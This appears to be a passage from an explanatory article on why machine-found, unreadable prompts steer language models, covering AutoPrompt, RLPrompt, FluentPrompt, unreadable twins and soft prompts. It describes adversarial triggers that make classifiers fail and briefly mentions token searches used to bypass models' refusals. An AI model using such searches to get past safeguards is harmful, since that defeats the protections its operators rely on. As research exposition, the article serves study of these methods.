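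The theory does not show that ordinary prompts work this way, since an instruction can be evidence for the task because of what it says. Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of Xie and colleagues' work describes a task description as an explicit observation of the hidden task, and examples as noisy evidence for it. Wenliang and colleagues mention that one can simply ask a language model for a sequence with 70 per cent ones, but they place this request outside their theory, which does not cover instruction tuning.

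The theory also risks explaining too much, because for almost any strange prompt one can imagine a pretraining distribution that would make it the best choice. Wenliang and colleagues say that a proper test would require pretraining several language models on data whose hidden features the experimenters control. Even in the coin experiments, where they controlled those features, the theory did not explain every result. When the target was the 60 per cent coin and prompts could have up to 15 flips, searches on the trained networks often ended near ten heads and five tails. Searches on the ideal predictor did not favour such prompts, so the cause must lie in the networks.

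Wenliang and colleagues call their binary sequences "drastic simplifications of natural language data" and make no definite claims about large models. Their coin networks were small, with a single main layer, and their definition of the best prompt relies on an ideal predictor that no real network matches exactly. Genewein and colleagues add that limited data, imperfect training and inputs unlike the training data can all make a network deviate from the Bayesian ideal.

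The Bayesian explanation may not hold for unreadable prompts, because they are unlike the training data. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that gibberish may exploit the biases of pretraining much as an all-heads prompt does, but they tested no gibberish. Training is guaranteed to lead to Bayesian predictions only on average over texts from the pretraining distribution. About one in twelve training sequences begins with five heads, so handling them badly would raise a network's average loss. A string like the one about stars almost never occurs in pretraining, so a network can respond to it in a very un-Bayesian way with almost no increase in that loss.

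## How unreadable prompts are found by searching over tokens

Nobody would think to try a string that almost never occurs in pretraining data, so a program has to find it. Researchers wrote the first such programs to make classifiers fail.

### From misspelled news to universal triggers

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a network that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four categories. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's answer from World, with 57 per cent confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95 per cent. Finding such a change by trial and error would require running the network on every possible swap at every position. HotFlip instead runs the network once, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and uses it to estimate the effect of every swap. Changing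 about 4 per cent of a story's characters was typically enough to fool the network. Human readers sorted the altered stories almost as well as the originals.

HotFlip looks for a separate change to each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a few words that would mislead a model when placed before any text. One target was a classifier of film reviews. They started from "the the the" and barred words that express sentiment, since the search might otherwise return words like "amazing". The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Another string, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. Neither string makes sense, but Fiennes is an actor's surname and Blutarsky is a character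 in a film comedy.

A trigger works like a prompt because it is a fixed string that steers the output for every input. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same search for the opposite purpose, to find strings that make the right answer more probable.

### AutoPrompt step by step

Shin and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. To classify a review as positive or negative, they add some tokens and a blank after it, as in "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___." The model gives a probability for each word that could fill the blank. AutoPrompt adds up the probabilities of a few words that stand for "positive", such as "marvelous", does the same for "negative", and picks the label with the larger total. It searches for the five words between the review and the blank, and uses the same five for every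 review.

1. Fill the five positions with a placeholder. AutoPrompt uses the model's own token for a blank, though other starting tokens are possible.
2. Run the model on a batch of labelled reviews and compute the gradient of the loss at the embedding in one position. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct label.
3. For every token v in the vocabulary, estimate how the loss would change if v took that position: (embedding of v − current embedding) · gradient.
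4. Keep the candidates with the lowest estimates, usually 10 or 100 of them.
5. Put each candidate into the prompt, run the model on a second batch of reviews, and accept the one that does best.
6. Repeat with other positions and new batches, and finally return the prompt that did best on reviews held back from the search.

The dot in step 3 means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is at (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient there is (0.4, −0.2). A candidate at (−0.5, 0.5) differs from the current token by (−1, 0), so its estimate is −1 × 0.4 + 0 × (−0.2) = −0.4. The table gives this estimate and two others, and its last column shows the true change if the loss at a point (x, y) is 0.5(x − 0.1)² + 0.1(y − 1.5)², which has exactly this gradient at the current token.

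| Candidate | Difference | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0) | −0.4 | +0.10 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.3 | +0.45 |

The slope is accurate only for small moves, so the estimate ranks the first candidate highest even though it would make the prompt worse. The search then runs the model on the first two candidates, which reveals the error, and accepts the second. It correctly skips the third here, but it would also skip a good token with a bad estimate.

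The estimate saves computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every replacement at one position would take about 32,000 runs per batch. AutoPrompt needs one run, one gradient computation, and up to 100 further runs to test the candidates. Even so, the search for the sentiment prompts took two days on eight graphics cards.

### Scores against hand-written prompts

The sentiment test was SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Before running the search, Shin and colleagues wrote their own prompt, "this movie was ___.", with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the two possible answers. BERT classified 63.2 per cent of the sentences correctly with this prompt and 82.3 per cent with the one AutoPrompt found. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.2 to 91.4 per cent.

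The tokens in the prompt may not account for all of AutoPrompt's improvement over the hand-written prompt. AutoPrompt also chooses the words that count as "positive" and "negative", and it can use several for each label, while the hand-written prompt had one for each. Using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, whereas the number of tokens in the prompt made little difference. The comparison also included only one hand-written prompt, which worked far better with RoBERTa than with BERT.

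The second test was fact retrieval, in which a model completes sentences like "Obama was born in ___." The test set covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, and an answer counts only if the model's most probable word is correct. Hand-written prompts scored 31.1 per cent with BERT. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had raised this to 39.6 per cent by collecting and paraphrasing ordinary phrases and combining the answers. AutoPrompt reached 43.3 per cent with a single prompt for each relation.

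The results vary widely between relations. For "is the capital of", the hand-written prompt scored 73.9 per cent and AutoPrompt's scored 40.2. For a sports player's position, "plays in ___ position" scored 0.5 per cent, while "played colors skier ↔ defensive ___" scored 41.7. The hand-written wording fits music or chess as well as sport, while "skier" and "defensive" in the unreadable prompt point to sport. For citizenship, the hand-written prompt "is ___ citizen" scored zero. It invites an adjective, but the correct answers are names of countries. The best phrase that Jiang and colleagues had found, "is a citizen of ___", scored 41.5 per cent, and AutoPrompt's "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___" scored 46.7, so most of its gain over the hand-written prompt was available in plain English.

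Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised a more serious doubt about whether all of AutoPrompt's correct answers came from BERT's knowledge. They re-scored its prompts at 42.2 per cent, close to the original figure. But the search uses up to 1,000 known facts per relation, and those facts have patterns that a prompt could pick up. A simple word-counting classifier fitted to the same facts, without a language model, got 24.6 per cent of the test facts right. They then gave BERT random input embeddings, which erased what it had learned about individual words, and searched for prompts again. The new prompts still produced some correct answers.

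For example, Zhong and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the answers in the relation between a place and its continent are "Antarctica". AutoPrompt scored 70.4 per cent on this relation, against 25.4 per cent for the prompt "is located in ___". A prompt could score about 70 per cent just by making "Antarctica" the most probable word. Shin and colleagues tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and known answers from the prompts, but they acknowledge that their prompts often just raise the probability of the most common answer. Such prompts do contain information about the task, but it is crude, and nobody could find it by reading them.

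### Searching without the model's gradient

AutoPrompt needs access to the model's internals to compute a gradient, but companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its outputs. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, replaced the gradient with trial and error. A second, much smaller network writes a prompt one token at a time. The program attaches the prompt to the training examples, runs the main model, and turns the answers into a reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the small network so that it writes high-reward prompts more often. Only the small network needs gradients, so the method can work with just the main model's outputs. After training, the prompt can be used without the small network.

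For classification tasks, Deng and colleagues base the reward on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most probable wrong one. They multiply the gap by 200 if the answer is right and by 180 if it is wrong. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a right answer gets a reward of 120 and an equally confident wrong answer gets −108. They designed this reward to encourage a correct answer on each example, because a simpler reward can favour prompts that push every input towards the same label.

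RLPrompt's search used only 16 training examples per label, plus another 16 per label to choose among the prompts. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large scored 92.5 per cent with RLPrompt's five-token prompts and 82.8 with a hand-written "It was ___." The best English prompt, an instruction that explained the task and the labels, scored 89.0. Averaged over seven sentiment and news datasets, RLPrompt scored 75.8 per cent and the short hand-written prompts 68.6. AutoPrompt, with the same examples, scored 75.0 on SST-2 and averaged 56.7. It did worse than the hand-written prompt on all seven datasets, so its earlier success seems to have depended on plenty of labelled data.

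Deng and colleagues used the same label words for each prompt they compared. They also tried three pairs of label words on SST-2, and RLPrompt beat the hand-written prompt by at least 10 points with each pair. These results are better evidence than AutoPrompt's scores that the tokens themselves help.

### Gibberish that works on other models

Deng and colleagues searched for two-token prompts on seven models from the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, then tested each prompt on all seven with SST-2. Prompts found on GPT-2-medium scored 90.5 per cent on RoBERTa-large, almost matching the 90.7 for RoBERTa-large's own prompts. Prompts found on RoBERTa-large scored 80.9 on GPT-2-medium, compared with 82.1 for GPT-2-medium's own. Other pairs did much worse. Prompts found on a small version of RoBERTa scored 59.3 on GPT-2-small, whose own prompts scored 80.5, and guessing would score about 50. Prompts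 usually transferred better to a larger model than to a smaller one.

Deng and colleagues conclude that different models have learned shared structures for prompting. For sentiment, some of what they share is ordinary English. The search kept finding words like "absolutely", "totally" and "downright". With "Absolutely" alone before the blank, RoBERTa-large scored 91.7 per cent and GPT-2-large 87.8, each within a point of its best result from the search. Reviewers write "absolutely" before "great" and "terrible", so we might expect any model trained on English to respond to it. Ordinary usage doesn't explain "imentariesariesaryary", which the search found for news topics and which scored 80 per cent with RoBERTa-large, compared with 76.9 for the hand-written prompt.

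### Why the strings are unreadable

All these searches score a prompt by its effect on the model's answers, with no reward for fluency. Readable prompts are a tiny share of all token sequences, so the searches rarely end at one. Replacing one token at a time makes a readable result even less likely, because the search usually has to pass through broken sentences to get from one good sentence to another, and nothing in the score steers it back to grammatical ones. Useless tokens can also stay in the prompt if no replacement scores better. Rakotonirina and colleagues have tested for such tokens by deleting tokens one by one.

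Even a search that starts from sensible text can end in gibberish. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) start with randomly chosen worked examples and use an evolutionary search to delete tokens from them. They report that the incoherent text that remains always matches or beats the leading methods for automatic prompt optimization, whether or not the model has been aligned. Deng and colleagues could not make so broad a claim, because they had tested no model larger than GPT-2-xl, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers have also used searches over tokens to bypass models' refusals.

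### What fluency costs

If unreadable prompts work because they are unreadable, restricting the search to fluent text should make the prompts perform worse. Researchers measure fluency by perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means that each token was, on average, as hard for a language model to predict as a choice among 13 equally probable ones. Random strings of tokens have perplexities in the hundreds of thousands or more.

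Deng and colleagues found that prompts worked much less well when they were made readable. They had GPT-2-xl rewrite negative restaurant reviews as positive ones and vice versa, and gave each rewrite a combined score for content, sentiment and grammar. RLPrompt's prompts, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", averaged 61.4 out of 100. They then limited the small network to the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability at each point. The prompts became readable, for instance "I love my life (", but the score fell to about 47. The rewrites still had the right sentiment but kept much less of the original content. This is unsurprising, because "I love my life" sets a cheerful tone but doesn't indicate that there is a text to rewrite.

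But fluency itself cannot explain the loss, because one of three hand-written prompts scored 62.3, about the same as the best unreadable prompts. It put the review after "Here is some text:" and then continued "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive:". The search was limited to five tokens, so it could not have found this prompt. The loss shows only that good fluent prompts are hard to find within that limit.

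Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, found no cost at all. Their method, FluentPrompt, adds the prompt's own improbability to the quantity that the search minimizes:

loss = (1 − λ) × task loss − λ × log P(prompt)

The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. At each step the program moves the prompt's embeddings slightly down the gradient, adds random noise so that different runs find different prompts, and replaces each one with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. The table compares five-token prompts found with and without the fluency term on GPT-2-large for three tasks, which are film reviews, Amazon product reviews and news topics.

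| Task | No added tokens | Unreadable prompt | Readable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.5% | 87.6% | 87.5% (Kubrick, "The Shining) |
| Amazon | 75.8% | 82.2% | 83.1% (scathing.) |
| AG News | 49.7% | 69.3% | 71.1% (netflix/genre/netflix) |

The unreadable prompts all had perplexities above 100,000, while the Kubrick prompt had 13.1. With ten tokens, a fluency weight of 0.003 raised average accuracy on all three tasks, from 87.6 to 88.9 per cent on SST-2 and from 75.3 to 86.4 on Amazon. The size of the Amazon gain reflects a poor search more than a benefit of fluency, because without the fluency term the search's ten-token prompts did no better than an empty prompt. Shi and colleagues also picked the best of several fluency weights, which favours the fluent prompts in the comparison. Even with the fluency term, these ten-token prompts were not very fluent. If Shi and colleagues' logarithms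 are natural, the average perplexity on SST-2 was still around 19,000. Melamed and colleagues also tried a fluency penalty when they searched for unreadable twins.

None of FluentPrompt's readable prompts states the task. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-2-large is not instruction-tuned. They found that the effective prompts share two features, the first being that they match the task's topic. The best prompts for film reviews, together with continuations written by GPT-3, contained about 23 words typical of the task, against about one for random sentences continued the same way. Random sentences used as prompts scored 67.2 per cent, hardly better than no prompt.

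The second feature is balance. A model may lean towards "positive" before it has seen any review because the word is more common in its training data, and a prompt like "disappointing." can offset this. Shi and colleagues measured the lean by giving the model a neutral text such as "This is a movie review" and checking how evenly it divided its probability between the labels. Prompts that produced a more even division tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.75 (1 would be perfect agreement).

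Shi and colleagues then searched for prompts using only topic and balance, without any correct labels. The resulting prompts scored 88.2 per cent on SST-2, about as well as those tuned on labelled reviews. The prompt "Kubrick, 'The Shining" therefore steers GPT-2-large without any instruction to judge the text, though it does provide relevant information by indicating that the text is about films.

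## Unreadable prompts that match the effect of readable ones

AutoPrompt and RLPrompt search for prompts that make a model answer correctly, while Melamed and colleagues (EMNLP 2024) searched for prompts that make a model respond as it would to another prompt, whether or not the response is correct. They call two prompts functionally similar when the KL divergence between their output distributions is small. An unreadable twin is an unreadable string that is functionally similar to a readable prompt. This definition depends only on the model's outputs, so it leaves open whether the twin has any content.

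### From divergence to likelihood

Let p* be the original prompt and p a candidate twin. The KL divergence is the difference between two averages, both taken over answers d that the model gives to p*:

KL = average of log P(d | p*) − average of log P(d | p)

The first average is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the smallest divergence is the one with the largest second average. With a sample of n answers, d₁ to dₙ, the search therefore looks for the p that maximizes

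log P(d₁ | p) + log P(d₂ | p) + … + log P(dₙ | p)

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the winner is the prompt that makes the sampled answers, taken together, most probable. Statisticians call this prompt the maximum-likelihood estimate.

In the earlier example with two possible answers, the readable prompt gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the two unreadable candidates gave it 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose ten answers to the readable prompt contain nine "yes" and one "no". This sample has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001, under the first candidate and 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 0.027, under the second. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 3.31, or 0.331 per answer, which equals the difference between the candidates' divergences of 0.368 and 0.037.

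The search needs only the sampled answers, not the original prompt, so Melamed and colleagues could give GPT-4 the same problem and compare its solution with the search's.

### A hundred instructions

They drew 100 prompts at random from Alpaca, a dataset for instruction tuning, and had Vicuna-7B generate 100 answers to each. GPT-4 read the answers and suggested five prompts that could have produced them, and the researchers picked one at random. The search used greedy coordinate gradient, a method closely related to AutoPrompt's. It began with arbitrary tokens in a cold start and with the chosen suggestion in a warm start. These are three of the warm-start results.

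| Original prompt | GPT-4's reconstruction | Unreadable twin |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? (14.0) | True Hay jy problem которы vil causedә To use zou AI (4.3) |
| Identify the associations to the following word: eternity. | Can you enumerate some significant associations or ideas related to 'eternity'? (12.9) | mérajaÚobe associations asíóbereò 'eternity' (3.9) |
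| Name two electrical insulators. | Which two materials are often used as electrical insulators? (8.7) | fasst two Namen ihrererme heat Gem electaler insulators других (3.5) |

Over all 100 prompts, the warm-start strings came closer to the original than GPT-4's reconstructions 92 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the search starts from GPT-4's suggestion and tries to find changes that lower the score, so it can hardly end up with something worse. In at least four cases it found no improvement and returned the suggestion unchanged, so the "twin" of "Calculate 7 times 5." is the readable "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5."

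The comparison is fairer when the optimization starts from arbitrary tokens (a cold start). Those strings beat GPT-4's sentences 54 per cent of the time, which is roughly a draw. Even a draw is surprising, because it means that such a string is about as likely as a GPT-4 sentence to come close to the original prompt.

The search also failed badly on some prompts. One asked Vicuna to put "He found the lost key beneath the sofa" into the passive. The warm-start string contains "passive voice" but mentions neither the key nor the sofa, and it scored 43.3. The twins do best when the original prompt contains little more than a topic and a type of task, as with "Generate a Christmas carol.", whose twin scored 1.2.

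### Restricting the search to better English

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the strings more readable. First, they added a fluency penalty like FluentPrompt's. The resulting strings still did better than GPT-4's reconstructions 81 per cent of the time, but did worse than ordinary warm-start strings 70 per cent of the time. Second, they removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, leaving only those that occur in a body of English text. This made no significant difference to the scores, so the Cyrillic letters and other exotic characters do not seem essential.

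Neither experiment shows what readable prompts can achieve, because neither produced many readable prompts. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search with the fluency penalty found "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used", which scored an excellent 0.7 but is not fluent. The two kinds of warm start also began from separately drawn GPT-4 suggestions, so comparisons on a single prompt partly reflect which one had the better starting sentence.

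### When a paraphrase is further away than gibberish

By the earlier definition of a message, a paraphrase should have the same effect as the original. Here, sentences that mean nearly the same as the original often scored worse than strings with no evident meaning. GPT-4's reconstructions are imperfect examples because GPT-4 saw only the answers and sometimes copied details from them. For "Suggest an interesting book to read." it proposed asking for an inspiring book about starting a business, which scored 27.4. But "Describe the process by which a star is formed." is a faithful paraphrase of "Describe the star formation process.", and it scored 13.2, three times the twin's 4.4.

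One reason is that the search optimized the strings on the same measure that Melamed and colleagues used to compare them, while GPT-4 got no feedback on how its suggestions scored. A fair test would give a search over readable sentences the same feedback. The strings may also fit peculiarities of the 100 sampled answers, since Melamed and colleagues mention a separate set of answers for testing only in their work on soft prompts. Their full results list up to three readable candidates for each prompt, because they drew separate suggestions for different versions of the search. In at least a dozen cases, one of these candidates beats the warm-start twin. For example, "What was the major cause of the ice age?" scored 2.2 against the twin's 10.4, where lower is better.

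The sensitivity of KL divergence to an answer's wording matters more. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." means the same as "Calculate 7 times 5.", yet it scored 4.7, worse than the twin about stars. Vicuna probably repeats the question's wording in its answer, and anyone who wanted the product would find the two answers equally good. A high score for a paraphrase therefore shows that a prompt's wording has effects of its own, as with the caller's accent, but not that the model missed the prompt's meaning.

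### The words that survive

The twins also have more meaning than they appear to. "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil.", keeps "aerate soil". Those words may come from the warm start, GPT-4's suggestion "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", but the search itself restored "two" (as the Hungarian "két") and "ways", and dropped the garden. The string is therefore closer in content to the original than GPT-4's question is, which is a good reason for it to be closer in effect.

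For the prompt about AI, GPT-4 suggested "issues" where the original has "problems", and the search similarly put "problem" back. A reader who knows several languages can understand more of the string. "Hay" is Spanish for "there are", "которы" is most of the Russian word for "which", and "vil" is Danish for "will", so parts of it read like "there are problem which will caused to use AI".

Cold starts confirm that such words are not just left over from the starting sentence. A cold start for the prompt about stars ended in "stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed", which scored 5.3 and contains most of "astronomy" and "production". For the soil prompt, the cold-start string had "twee" (Dutch for "two") and "way" but neither "soil" nor "aeration", and it scored 23.2, worse than GPT-4's question. Rare nouns are good at indicating a topic, and Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025)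 later found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data.

This evidence counts against the argument's second premise, that such prompts contain no information about the task. It does not undermine the first premise, because the strings do steer Vicuna, and a person given only the string about soil would still find it a strange way to ask.

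### Transfer to other models

Melamed and colleagues tested whether the twins depend on Vicuna by giving the 100 warm-start strings to 14 models. GPT-4 then rated how well each response answered the original prompt, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully). The table shows how many strings received each rating for nine of the models.

| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
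| Vicuna-7B | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| mistral-small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the twins are more than an artefact of the score, because the search never optimized them for GPT-4's ratings or for the other models. Gemini Pro, which Google developed separately, got more top ratings than Vicuna or Llama 2, the model Vicuna was trained from, so similarity to Vicuna does not explain the pattern. If the twins worked by exploiting quirks of Vicuna's parameters, they should work best on Vicuna. The result is less surprising if they contain enough of the request for a capable model to guess the rest, since another model may sometimes guess better than Vicuna.

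In support, Rakotonirina and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the machine-made prompts that transfer best contain a larger share of English words. Melamed and colleagues did not run the same test on GPT-4's readable reconstructions, so there is no figure to compare with the 75 or the 36. A sentence like "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" would presumably do well on all 14 models, although its KL score is five times the twin's.

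The Gemini, GPT and Claude models seldom got a middle rating. They mostly either answered the original prompt faithfully or didn't answer it at all. This may be because they are more inclined to ask what a garbled request means, but the ratings alone can't confirm that explanation.

A second transfer test used Pythia, a family of base models that differ only in size, and scored the strings by KL divergence. The original prompts were 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a dataset of everyday situations, and every search used a cold start. Strings found on the smallest model (70 million parameters) had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model but 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Strings found on the larger model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest.

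Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins transfer well from large models to small ones but badly from small to large. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite for their classification prompts. The two results may not conflict, because labelling a film review correctly is much less demanding than reproducing a distribution over whole texts. The transfer from large to small is also weaker than Melamed and colleagues' conclusion suggests, since 18.0 is still well above the 13.3 that the smallest model's own strings achieve.

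### Shuffling and replacing tokens

If a twin worked only as a bag of topic words, the order of its tokens wouldn't matter. To test this, Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each original prompt and of its twin, and measured how far the output distribution moved. The original was more sensitive to order than its twin in 100 per cent of pairs for each of the seven Pythia models, 97 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-2, 84 per cent for Google's Gemma-2B and 25 per cent for Mistral-7B. All the models except Pythia used warm starts.

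For Vicuna, the share was 52 per cent with cold starts and 39 per cent with warm starts. Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna, although the 95 per cent interval for warm starts, 29 to 48, just excludes 50 per cent. Warm-start twins often keep phrases such as "aerate soil" intact, and shuffling breaks them up. The bag-of-words account therefore fits Pythia and Phi-2 fairly well, but not Mistral or Vicuna.

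They also tested whether a twin consists of a few effective keywords and some filler. They replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a token that stands for unknown text. Replacing a token generally shifted the output more for the twins than for the originals, especially in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2. If most of a twin were filler, most replacements would have changed nothing.

So the odd tokens do have an effect, but they may contribute little to the match between the twin and the original prompt. Ordinary sentences are redundant, and "Describe star formation process" is as clear as the full instruction, but a search limited to a dozen or so tokens favors ones that each have some effect, even if only on the wording of the answer. The test also measures how far the output moves from the twin's own output, not whether it still resembles the original's. Deleting tokens, as Rakotonirina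 and colleagues did, is a more direct way to find out which ones are needed.

### Similar, not identical

In their abstract, Melamed and colleagues write that the twins "provably elicit similar behavior". One reason they give for using KL divergence is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can disagree. The limit applies to the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers:

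total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the twin about AI, which scores 4.3, the right-hand side is 1.47 if the logarithms are natural. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing here. It is informative only when the divergence is below 2, and most of the twins score higher. Even at 1.2, the score for the Christmas carol, the probabilities could differ by up to 0.77.

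That is a worst case, and the ratings on Vicuna, the model the search made the twins for, better show how they behave in practice. Of the 100 strings, 71 led to a faithful answer, 22 to a partial one and 7 to a wrong one. These are good results for strings that look like noise, but they don't show that the strings can replace the originals. Premise 1, that some unreadable prompts steer a model as well as readable ones, holds for the best twins and only roughly for the typical one.

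### Later models

All the models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. A test from 2026 bears on the failure of the fluency penalty. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that searches return gibberish because they ask only how probable a prompt makes an answer and ignore how probable the prompt itself is. By Bayes' rule, the most probable prompt given an answer is the one that maximizes

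log P(answer | prompt) + log P(prompt)

They further trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on factual questions, then used 371 question-and-answer pairs to test searches for questions that would lead to given answers. Without the second term, greedy coordinate gradient found strings that made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but the strings had almost no fluency. With the second term, and still starting from random tokens, it found strings that made the answers about as probable as the real questions did, but were still much less fluent.

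Their own method starts with a question written by a second copy of the model, which was trained to generate questions from answers. It then proposes random replacements, insertions and deletions, and accepts or rejects each one according to the combined probability. The resulting questions were more fluent than those from any other method they compared, and made the answers only modestly less probable than the real questions did. Melamed and colleagues' fluency penalty may therefore have failed because their search was bad at finding readable prompts, rather than because readable prompts are much worse. The comparison is indirect, since the target here was a single short answer rather than a distribution over long ones.

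Other recent work tests unreadable text on newer models but doesn't use twins. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) studies whether one model can understand text that another has compressed. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that a wide range of open and commercial models can answer questions about garbled passages. Its search keeps the garbled strings that models are most likely to translate back into the original, so it selects for preserved content, whereas Melamed and colleagues selected strings only for their effect.

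## Soft prompts, or trained vectors in place of words

Unreadable strings still consist of tokens, and some of those tokens are words, like the "aerate soil" that remained in one of the twins. A soft prompt has no tokens, so it cannot contain a stray keyword. But its vectors have to be trained on examples of the task, so they may store information about it.

### Prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues call their method prompt tuning. They used T5, a Google model that reads one text and writes another, and placed L trainable vectors before the embeddings of the input. If the input has n tokens, the model then processes L + n vectors as it would process any text. Training works like this:

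1. Choose starting values for the L vectors, for example random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, or the embeddings of the possible answers.
2. Put the vectors in front of each example in a batch, run the model, and compute the same kind of loss as AutoPrompt does.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the L vectors. The calculation runs back through every layer, but the model's own parameters stay frozen.
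4. Move the vectors a small step down the gradient, and repeat with a new batch.

Unlike AutoPrompt, this method can use ordinary gradient descent, because the vectors can take any value. Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step.

The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, and full fine-tuning changes all of them, producing a separate copy of the model for each task. A soft prompt of five vectors, each 4,096 numbers long, has only 20,480 trainable numbers. Lester and colleagues usually used 100 vectors, or 409,600 numbers, which is less than a 20,000th of the model.

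"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" tested soft prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. On the smaller T5 models, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single trained vector gave strong results, and the choice of starting values no longer mattered.

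Soft prompts also did better than written ones. A T5 model with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3 with a written prompt, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger. The comparison favours the soft prompt, which was trained on the full labelled datasets, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples. But when Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's written prompts to T5, it scored far below GPT-3 models of comparable size. Trained vectors therefore work much better on T5 than those particular prompts, which were written for GPT-3.

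### Vectors at every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) had presented a more powerful method a few months earlier. One of its tasks was to turn a small table, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", into a sentence, such as "Starbucks serves coffee." In preliminary tests, GPT-2 could not do this from a written instruction.

Training a soft prompt sets only the input vectors, and the model computes the vectors at those positions in later layers. Prefix tuning instead trains the key and the value at each prefix position in every layer, so later tokens can attend to vectors that the model might never compute from any input. GPT-2-medium has 24 layers, and each key or value has 1,024 numbers, so one prefix position takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 trained numbers, compared with 1,024 for one soft prompt position.

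The table shows the effect on BLEU scores for restaurant descriptions written by GPT-2-medium.

| What training changes | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 vector at the input | 48.1 |
| 10 vectors at the input | 62.2 |
| 20 vectors at the input | 61.9 |
| A prefix at every layer | 69.7 |
| All of the model's parameters | 68.2 |

Twenty vectors at the input did no better than ten, so a longer soft prompt did not make up for the lack of trained vectors in the later layers. The full prefix scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning, with about 0.1 per cent as many trainable numbers. GPT-2-medium has only 345 million parameters, so the weaker results from training vectors only at the input fit Lester and colleagues' finding that soft prompts need a large model.

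When training examples were scarce, Li and Liang got much better results by starting training from the model's internal vectors for real words than from random numbers. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked only slightly better than unrelated words like "elephant" or "divide". Most of the benefit therefore came from starting in a state that the model normally produces, rather than from the words' meanings.

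### What a prefix does in one attention layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) derives what a prefix can change in a single attention layer. The attention weight on a token is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. If three input tokens have exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a prefix vector with an exponential of 10 raises the sum from 10 to 20, so the prefix gets a weight of 0.5 and the other weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Because the prefix changes only the sum, the second token still gets half as much attention as the first.

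Write α for the weight on the prefix and v for the prefix's value vector. Then

new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × v

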